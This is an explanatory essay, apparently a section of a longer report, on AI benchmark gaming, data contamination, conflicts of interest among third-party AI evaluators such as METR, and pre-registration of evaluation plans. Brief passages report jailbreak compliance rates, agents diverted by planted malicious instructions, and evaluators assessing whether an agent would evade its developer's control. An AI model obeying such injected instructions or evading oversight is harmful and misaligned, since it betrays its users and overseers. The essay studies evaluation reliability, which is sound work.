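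In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. The arena changed its rules to prevent a repeat. But the old rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Although visitors did prefer the customised model's answers, the score was misleading because Meta used it to promote a different model.

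The public version was mediocre by comparison, but Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* still ranks it 15th of the 101 models in the organisation's capability index at the time of its release.

A more serious accusation appeared at the same time in an anonymous post on a Chinese website. The writer, supposedly a Meta employee who had resigned, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes a translation. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Meta had released the model without its training data, so outsiders could not check the accusation or the denial.

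In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This supports the complaint about the arena and suggests that Meta did something similar elsewhere, but LeCun was not talking about training on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama and was leaving after disagreements with the new management. His remark is useful evidence from a senior insider, but he may not have seen the events himself.

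The affair damaged trust inside Meta as well as outside it. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. When Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, Kahn reminded readers of the Llama 4 scores and made his praise conditional on independent tests (*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Users had been able to compare the Llama 4 model they received with the one in the benchmark table, but they could not do this with Muse Spark because nobody outside Meta could download it.

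### Never settled: private arena tests and FrontierMath

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, accused the arena of favouring a few large companies. The arena let developers test models privately before release and then choose which to make public. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open models together received less than a third. Developers can train on this data to learn what the arena's visitors like.

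Choosing the best of many private results can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each rating has a typical random error of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will appear about 20 points better than it is. A smaller company that tests three versions can expect a boost of only 8 or 9 points. New votes will gradually correct a lucky rating after release, but by then the developer may have advertised it.

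The arena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It argued that a company that tests fewer models than its rivals has not been treated unfairly, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models nobody can use. But it accepted a suggestion to change how it selects models for comparison. Private testing can serve an honest purpose, because the versions usually differ and a developer may want to release the one people like best.

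Both sides agreed that private testing took place but disagreed about whether it distorted the rankings. The researchers had identified private models partly by asking them which company had made them, which can give wrong answers, while the arena held the full records. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, so they had an interest in the outcome, although that doesn't make them wrong.

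The FrontierMath dispute was about OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and its access to the problems. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, when earlier models had solved almost none. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the release of o3, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

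Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that it had made a mistake by not being more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI earlier, and that it was keeping some problems from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

The funding, access and secrecy are admitted, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In April 2025 the public version of o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test, which many readers took as a sign of cheating. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, possibly with much more computing power, and Epoch AI had used a newer set of problems. Comparing o3's scores on problems OpenAI had seen and problems it had not would be more informative, though a small held-out set can reveal only a large difference.

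Branford and Kraft argue that the arrangement undermined the conditions for a trustworthy benchmark. They are right that it made trust in the score depend on OpenAI's word. But they discuss it alongside Llama 4 as a case of gaming, and the evidence against OpenAI is weaker. Meta demonstrably reported a score from a model it had not released, while nobody has shown that OpenAI used its opportunity to cheat.

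Companies still publish scores that outsiders can't properly check. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the announcements from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when all four launched models within a week in early September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 68.3%.

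Marie thinks the companies probably used different test versions, time limits or harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). In one earlier study, a better harness raised an unchanged model's score by 10.7 percentage points. The discrepancies don't consistently favour the company publishing the scores, since Meta gave its rival's model almost twice the AutomationBench score that Anthropic did. But the companies disclosed only part of their methods, so readers can neither confirm nor rule out manipulation.

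### Refuted: none

None of the six cases ended with proof that an accusation was false. Al-Dahle may have told the truth about Llama 4, and OpenAI may have kept its promise about FrontierMath, but proving either would require a full audit of that company's training data. By contrast, Eggers, Garro and Grimmer could refute claims about the 2020 election because the vote counts were public.

### The penalty for disclosure

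| Claim | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soofi S trained on reworded GPQA questions | Proved | Published training data |
| Three companies' models had seen SWE-bench Verified material | Proved for some tasks | The models' answers |
| Grok 4.5 had an unfair advantage on CursorBench | Admitted | Cursor's own disclosure |
| Meta's arena score belonged to an unreleased model | Admitted | The arena's records and the public version of the model |
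| Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets | Denied, never settled | An anonymous post |
| Private testing distorted the arena's rankings | Disputed, never settled | Partial data and estimates |
| OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see most of it | Admitted | Epoch AI's disclosure |
| OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath | Never settled | None beyond opportunity |

The consortium behind Soofi S published the evidence that others used against it. It then had to withdraw scores and add a contamination notice to its model. A closed developer could have made the same labelling mistake and kept its scores.

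Judging developers by their known leaks is therefore unfair to open ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues warned in the case of Olmo 3. Suppose 30% of both open and closed models were accidentally trained on a test, and outsiders discover 80% of the leaks in open models but only 5% in closed ones. The public will hear about leaks in 24 of every 100 open models but only one or two of every 100 closed ones, so open developers will wrongly look far more careless.

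With the same invented numbers, 6 of the 76 open models with no known leak (about 8%) will have trained on the test, compared with about 29% of the closed models with no known leak. The lack of a known leak is therefore stronger evidence that a developer didn't train on the test if it let people search its data.

Six cases are too few to establish how often any of this happens. They also include only cases that became public, so they leave out any developer that cheated without being caught. Published data almost certainly makes a leak easier to prove, because of how investigators search for leaks. The evidence that being open draws more blame is much weaker. Only Soofi S is a clear example, and nobody measured how much people trusted its developers before and after the discovery.

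Some cases don't fit the pattern. OpenAI proved leaks in closed models by prompting them, and Cursor disclosed a leak in data that outsiders couldn't search. Llama 4 was only partly open. Anyone could download the model and see that it differed from the arena entry, but outsiders couldn't search its training data. Meta seems to have suffered more lasting damage than the Soofi consortium, and people blamed it mainly for what it had failed to explain. Disclosing a problem early may do a developer less damage than having someone else find it, but a developer confident that nobody can look has little reason to consider that.

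It is also unclear whether the penalty makes developers more secretive. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after the Llama 4 affair, but it had commercial reasons to do so and said it hoped to release later versions openly. None of the six cases includes a developer that withheld data because another had been punished for sharing it.

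## Checking a claim that the evaluator is captured

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath made people doubt o3's score, although nobody showed that the money had changed it. Arguments about evaluators often stall because the accuser proves that a tie exists, the evaluator replies that it did honest work, and neither can show whether the tie affected the result.

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result to another. Bias is a difference between the result the evaluator published and the one it would have published without the tie. Conflicts are often easy to prove, because jobs, marriages and donations leave records. To prove bias, an investigator has to work out what someone without the tie would have concluded from the same evidence.

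A conflict of interest can be a good reason to replace an evaluator even if there is no bias. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's conflict policy, which tells staff to write down any potential conflict in full, imagine publishing it, and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Because this test concerns trust, an evaluator can fail it even if its report is entirely correct.

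By the earlier calculation, a tie that raises a reader's suspicion of capture from 5% to 20% nearly halves the factor by which a "safe" verdict multiplies the odds of safety. Most people would call that a material loss. METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think, which is the weak point of its test.

### Routes of capture

An evaluator can come to depend on somebody in at least eight ways.

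| Route | Records that would show the tie | Why influence on a finding is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Contracts, and the share of the evaluator's income that comes from each client | A company can pick a lenient evaluator without ever asking for leniency |
| Future access | Access agreements, including who can end them and why | An evaluator may soften a finding to avoid a refusal that nobody has threatened |
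| Control over publication | Redaction rights, successive drafts and a log of requested changes | Some removals protect real secrets, and outsiders can't see the missing text |
| Job moves | Employment and consulting histories, job offers and the dates of any talks | People who move between companies and evaluators often have the rare skills the work needs |
| Funders' shareholdings | Lists of donors and intermediaries, and the AI shares each one owns | Money passes through several organisations, each with other reasons for its grants |
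| Family ties | Declarations of relatives' jobs, board seats and shares, and records of who withdrew from what | Private conversations leave no record |
| Shared outlook | Past writing, memberships and earlier employers | People may share a belief because the evidence supports it |
| Government interest | The office's legal duties, ministers' instructions and the reasons for choosing each test | Politicians can influence the choice of tests without touching any result |

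An evaluator under influence is more likely to move a serious flaw to an appendix, or skip the test that would have found it, than to report a false number. Even an openly stated choice can be hard to interpret. METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons of capabilities or safety between the four companies in its pilot. Whatever the reason, this spared the company that would have looked worst. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see.

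### When ties changed the findings

The best evidence that an evaluator's pay can corrupt its findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A court had ordered the state's more polluting plants to get a yearly audit from a private firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement at 233 plants, picked at random from 473 around Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

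For the 233 plants, the researchers changed the auditor's incentives over two years:

- They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor get rid of an honest one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the sites and repeated the readings.
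- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

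Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 such plants, although only 41 met the limit. At most 41 of those 93 passes (44%) could have been correct. Someone who knew only the true compliance rate would have given a plant a 41% chance of meeting the limit, so a pass from its auditor added almost no information.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of the sample to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

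The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Gujarat has since adopted random assignment. AI companies could copy the central payment fairly easily, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that companies would pay into. Random assignment would be harder with only a handful of qualified evaluators. The repeat visits worked because competent engineers using the same instrument should get about the same reading from a chimney, but competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether an AI agent would evade its developer's control.

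The evidence on this point from medicine is weaker, but there is more of it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. The company-funded studies were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They did not score worse on the usual checks for bias, so a reader who checked only the methods would probably have missed the problem. Companies may also choose to fund trials of the products most likely to work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias.

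A future job can influence an evaluator as well. Credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, sometimes go to work for a company they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts rated their future employers too generously, but not the other companies they covered.

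The prospect of a new job can also make an evaluator tougher. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined private law firms had on the whole been tougher enforcers, perhaps because winning cases was the best way to impress an employer, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. So it isn't safe to assume that a job move makes an evaluator lenient, or to estimate the size of a bias just from knowing that a tie exists.

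Investigators proved that staff had altered results in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. Every year the report ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company, and governments advertised their positions. The Bank suspended the rankings in 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and its board later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which searched internal documents and interviewed dozens of current and former employees.

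WilmerHale's *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021) found that a draft of the 2018 edition had put China in 85th place. At the time, the World Bank's leaders wanted China's support for a capital increase. Under pressure from senior leaders and their aides, staff changed several of China's figures, and the published report put China in 78th place, the same as the year before. The lawyers also found improper changes that helped Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition. The Bank abolished the rankings in September 2021.

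Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected WilmerHale's account of her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her on, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The drafts could prove that somebody had changed the numbers, but a full investigation did not settle who was to blame.

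These researchers and lawyers detected bias by repeating the measurement, comparing the verdict with those of evaluators without the tie, or reading the drafts. METR's critics have not yet done any of these.

### The dispute over METR

In August 2026 METR published its investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The next month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access inside the company. He named METR as an example and compared the plan to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Within days, critics were examining METR's connections. Some thought it was too close to AI companies, while others objected to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI disasters.

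**Family and jobs.** Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models.

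The spokesperson's answer is relevant because a board seat that did not yet exist could hardly have created a conflict. It doesn't establish whether anyone had discussed the appointment before METR finished, but a dated declaration could. Nobody has pointed to a passage in the investigation that the marriage changed. The new employee from Anthropic may be lenient out of friendship with former colleagues, or severe because of what they saw there. Any Anthropic shares they still held would be a clearer problem and easier to check.

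**Funders.** Bass (2026) made the broadest accusation, in a post on X that called for a congressional investigation. Bass alleged that the foundation Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and is the main funder of a network that includes METR, and concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll". METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by their employees or at their direction. Even if Bass is right about the shares, a grant from an Anthropic investor is a much weaker tie than a salary from Anthropic.

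Some invented numbers show how much weaker this incentive is. Suppose a foundation owns $5 billion of a developer's shares and gives away 5% of its wealth each year. If a lenient report raised the share price by 1%, the foundation would be $50 million richer and would give away an extra $2.5 million a year. An evaluator that received 2% of its grants would gain $50,000 a year. This is a small reward for risking its reputation, although the calculation leaves out the chance that an angry foundation would stop funding the evaluator altogether.

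Bass also accuses the same network of profiting from fear of AI. A mild report on Anthropic would therefore fit the accusation because it protects the shares, and a harsh one would fit because it spreads fear. Since any finding would fit, the findings can't be used to test the accusation. Anyone making it should be willing to say beforehand which results would count against it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) traces METR's funding. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but points to $10 million that METR received from a RAND programme Coefficient Giving had funded.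 Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR publishes the names of many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but names alone don't show what financial ties donors have to AI companies. For example, the list includes individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic in 2025. The investment isn't evidence of influence, but readers can take it into account only if they already know about it.

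**Access and free use of models.** METR turns down money from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, and paying full price wouldn't be a sensible way to prove its honesty. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy. METR could publish how many tokens each company gives it and how it uses them.

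The strongest objection is that METR depends on Anthropic for future access. Anthropic can end that access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, far too few to watch a company with thousands. Losing access would harm an evaluator much more than a small fall in the value of a donor's shares would. Every evaluator that needs a company's consent faces this risk, including those with no connection to effective altruism.

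METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges praises this candour but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw. The comparison is fair up to a point, but accountancy is a large profession in which a firm with a conflict can usually hand the work to another, whereas few people outside this small community know how to test the most advanced models.

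The two main complaints about METR imply opposite errors. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would make its reports too mild, while fear of AI disasters would make them too harsh. Both biases could be at work, perhaps in different people, but they wouldn't neatly cancel out.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic include findings that don't fit each group of critics' view. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected that a survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and that the argument left out the possibility of a substantial speed-up. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low,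 but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

So METR neither approves everything nor always raises the alarm. Critics could still make a subtler accusation, that METR criticises the quality of Anthropic's arguments but stops short of conclusions that would prevent a launch. Readers can't test this accusation well, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

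Comparing how often evaluators clear models won't soon show whether ties to developers bias them. Suppose evaluators without ties to the developer clear 60% of models and those with ties clear 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, an investigator would need about 80 evaluations from each group, all of comparable models. METR has published only a few detailed reviews of any one company. A more practical check would be to give a second team the same evidence and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

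*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions so that outsiders can do part of this checking themselves. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. Companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, although METR did not release its prompts or code. Publishing the evidence would help most against a shared outlook, since a critic with different beliefs could read the same evidence differently, but it can't reveal a test that the evaluator chose not to run.

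The alternatives to METR have conflicts too. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies, and that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. Rivals would have an incentive to judge each other too harshly. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it has chosen the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, which includes a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude.

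### The standard that evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its open letter on 18 September, the same week as the attacks on METR. Besides editorial control and a ban on payment that depends on the findings, the Forum asks for several protections against capture. AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, a condition Accenture might struggle to meet. Each company should use several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and their funding should continue if they publish unflattering findings.

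These conditions deal with future access better than a declaration of interests could, because they try to remove the company's power to punish, but they are not binding. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent academics, but also the heads of organisations that would do the evaluating. Those heads have an interest in companies accepting embedded evaluators, even if the conditions are sensible.

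The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of more detailed terms. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside a report. It requires that the company being evaluated not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. METR staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

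Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, the most detailed critic of these arrangements, published his first article on them on 28 November. It maps the links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities, describing billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He argues that the structure itself would make a reasonable person trust the evaluators less, so they fail METR's own test. He does not claim to have found an altered result.

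People involved in the Forum responded by sending him AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which lists what he considers loopholes in the standard:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
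- The ban on control covers the company under evaluation but not its competitors. An evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor to control it.
- The rules are too weak on family, friends and colleagues.
- The standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.
- Donors can have stakes in AI companies that nobody discloses.

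Bak-Coleman gives two examples of the gap on employment. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

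That second example is the most troubling tie in the dispute, because it closely resembles the position of the credit analysts who overrated their future employers. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, which counts in METR's favour because it told readers more than the checklist required. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and a stricter rule would have taken the evaluator off the project or postponed the talks.

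Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's influence is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a competitor of OpenAI may own part of a firm assessing it. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The conflict would push Goodfire to be harsher on OpenAI, and OpenAI accepted it as an assessor anyway. But if Goodfire reports a serious problem, OpenAI will be able to cite Anthropic's investment as a reason to dismiss the finding.

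The Forum does not appear to have answered the second article publicly by 5 December, two days after it came out, but its letter and the standard already contain parts of an answer. In the letter, the Forum admits that the list of conditions is incomplete and that the field needs much more work on standards. It also demands protected funding and freedom from retaliation, which addresses the problem of future access, at least on paper. The standard's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover a recent job or a job offer, but the checklist has no question about either, so an evaluator would have to decide for itself what counts.

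The gaps on recent jobs and job offers look easy to close by asking about the past four years and any current talks. Donors' shareholdings are harder to cover because a nonprofit can't force its donors to list their investments, but it could ask them and publish who refused. No wording will solve the problem of future access while companies can choose their evaluators.

### When the evaluator is a government

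Government testers don't need a developer's fees, but their employers have interests of their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, got its present name and duties in June 2025, and those duties create a conflict of interest. It is the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government. Its other duties include assessing foreign AI systems for security flaws and malign influence, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

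In September 2025, CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

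*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), by the software developer Eric Hartford, attacked the report, objecting that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and no sign that the models send users' data to China when people run them on their own computers. This objection challenges the conclusion but doesn't contradict the measurements. Lutnick's sentence blurred the difference between a model that is easy to misuse and one that spies on its users.

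The choice of American models also affected how bad DeepSeek looked. In January 2025 the technology company Cisco had tried 50 harmful prompts on an earlier DeepSeek model, and all of them worked. The success rate was 96% on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. Cisco sells security products, and it used different model versions and prompts from CAISI, so its results can't confirm CAISI's figures. They do support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but they also show that at least one well-known American model had nearly the same problem.

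The test of political narratives is the most open to objection, because CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's misleading claims. A model that repeated every misleading claim made by the US government could have received a perfect score. An evaluator without a national interest in the outcome would probably have tested for several governments' narratives and reported the results side by side.

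None of this shows that CAISI altered a result. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. Outsiders can also check much of this work, because both companies published these models for anyone to download. A laboratory in Beijing or Zurich can repeat the jailbreak tests and publish different numbers if CAISI got them wrong.

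When CAISI tests American companies, its duty to the industry would push it towards leniency. A biased finding against DeepSeek would be fairly easy to expose, but one in favour of an American developer could go unnoticed for years, because American models are mostly closed and the government may classify parts of the benchmarking.

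## Setting the rules before anyone knows the result

Many accusations against an evaluator concern a decision that someone could have made after seeing the scores, such as where to set the threshold or which runs to count. An evaluator can rule out most of these accusations by registering its plan, which means depositing a dated copy with a public registry before the test begins.

Anthropic's trials of biological "uplift", meaning how much better people perform with a model's help than without it, show why it matters when a threshold is set. Experts scored 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic had already set its threshold at 2. If it had chosen that number after seeing 1.97, few people would have thought the choice honest. Critics can still argue that 2 was the wrong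 threshold, or that the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but they could have made both arguments before the trial.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually full record of a registered study by OpenAI researchers. The team tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took users' conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. On 6 March 2026 they registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, along with their hypotheses and scoring rule. After the release they improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real figures.

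Their main hypothesis was that the method would beat assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). They also expected to beat predictions based on OpenAI's existing tests, and at first the evidence for this looked strong (p = 0.006). They then found mistakes in their data, including a figure copied as 74 cases per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had favoured their method in the main comparison. After the corrections, the second p-value rose to 0.047, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

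Readers can therefore see how each change affected the result. They still have to trust OpenAI that nobody looked at the figures before 21 April, because a registration date doesn't show what the planners already knew. A third-party evaluator can largely avoid this problem by registering its plan before the company gives it access to the model.

Plans need room for corrections. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a registered study of how test conditions affect safety scores, found a software fault that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points. Following the plan to the letter would have meant publishing that gap. The researchers fixed the fault, and the paper logs departures from the plan, including a change of main statistical method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to register their methods, their thresholds and the departures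 they will allow.

### Eight choices

| Choice | What the plan should state | Accusation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The ability, the kind of user and anything the test leaves out | The evaluator decided what it was testing once it saw where the model did badly |
| Threshold and consequences | The number, the treatment of close results, and who must do what | The evaluator moved the line |
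| Scoring rule | What counts as a correct or harmful answer, who grades it, and how to treat refusals and failed runs | The evaluator regraded the answers until it liked the total |
| Number of attempts | Tries per question, number of runs and when to stop | The evaluator kept the run it liked and hid the rest |
| Elicitation effort | Staff time, computing budget, tools and access | The evaluator barely tried, or kept going until it got the answer it wanted |
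| Custody of the items | Who holds them, who has seen them and what else those people sell | The developer saw the questions early |
| Comments on the draft | Who may comment, on what grounds and by when | The company secretly rewrote the report |
| Appeals | Who may appeal, on what grounds, and who decides | The evaluator invented a second chance for a favoured company |

Registration can't show that any of these choices is good. A captured evaluator could register an easy test with a generous threshold and follow the plan perfectly. Critics therefore need time to object to the plan before testing starts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, says that outside reviews of a test's design are most valuable early, while evaluators can still change the design.

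**Thresholds.** Many published thresholds are too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for drawing its line at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) turns such phrases into criteria that people can measure: who counts as a non-expert, which threats are in scope, and how much better specialists must grade the attack plans of people who had the model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

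The plan should also explain how to treat a result like 1.97. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A study that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one. Evaluators should claim safety only if the whole plausible range of the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

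*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance how strong the evidence from a clean result would be. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a model that answers 1 prompt in 100 harmfully from one that does so half as often. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the safer one rise by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. An evaluator who registers this calculation can't later present a small test as proof that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

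A threshold also needs a consequence, such as a delay or a new safeguard. Casper and three co-authors found no documented response to most of the significant warnings they studied. If the company agrees to a consequence in advance, outsiders can check whether it kept its word. If the company refuses, the evaluator can say so in the plan.

**Attempts.** A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Both numbers are accurate, so an evaluator who can choose between them afterwards could make the same model look weak or dangerous. Choosing the best of many private runs causes a similar problem, as the dispute over the chatbot arena showed. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI research agents, counts every audit that begins, including unfinished ones, so that nobody can hide a bad run by abandoning it.

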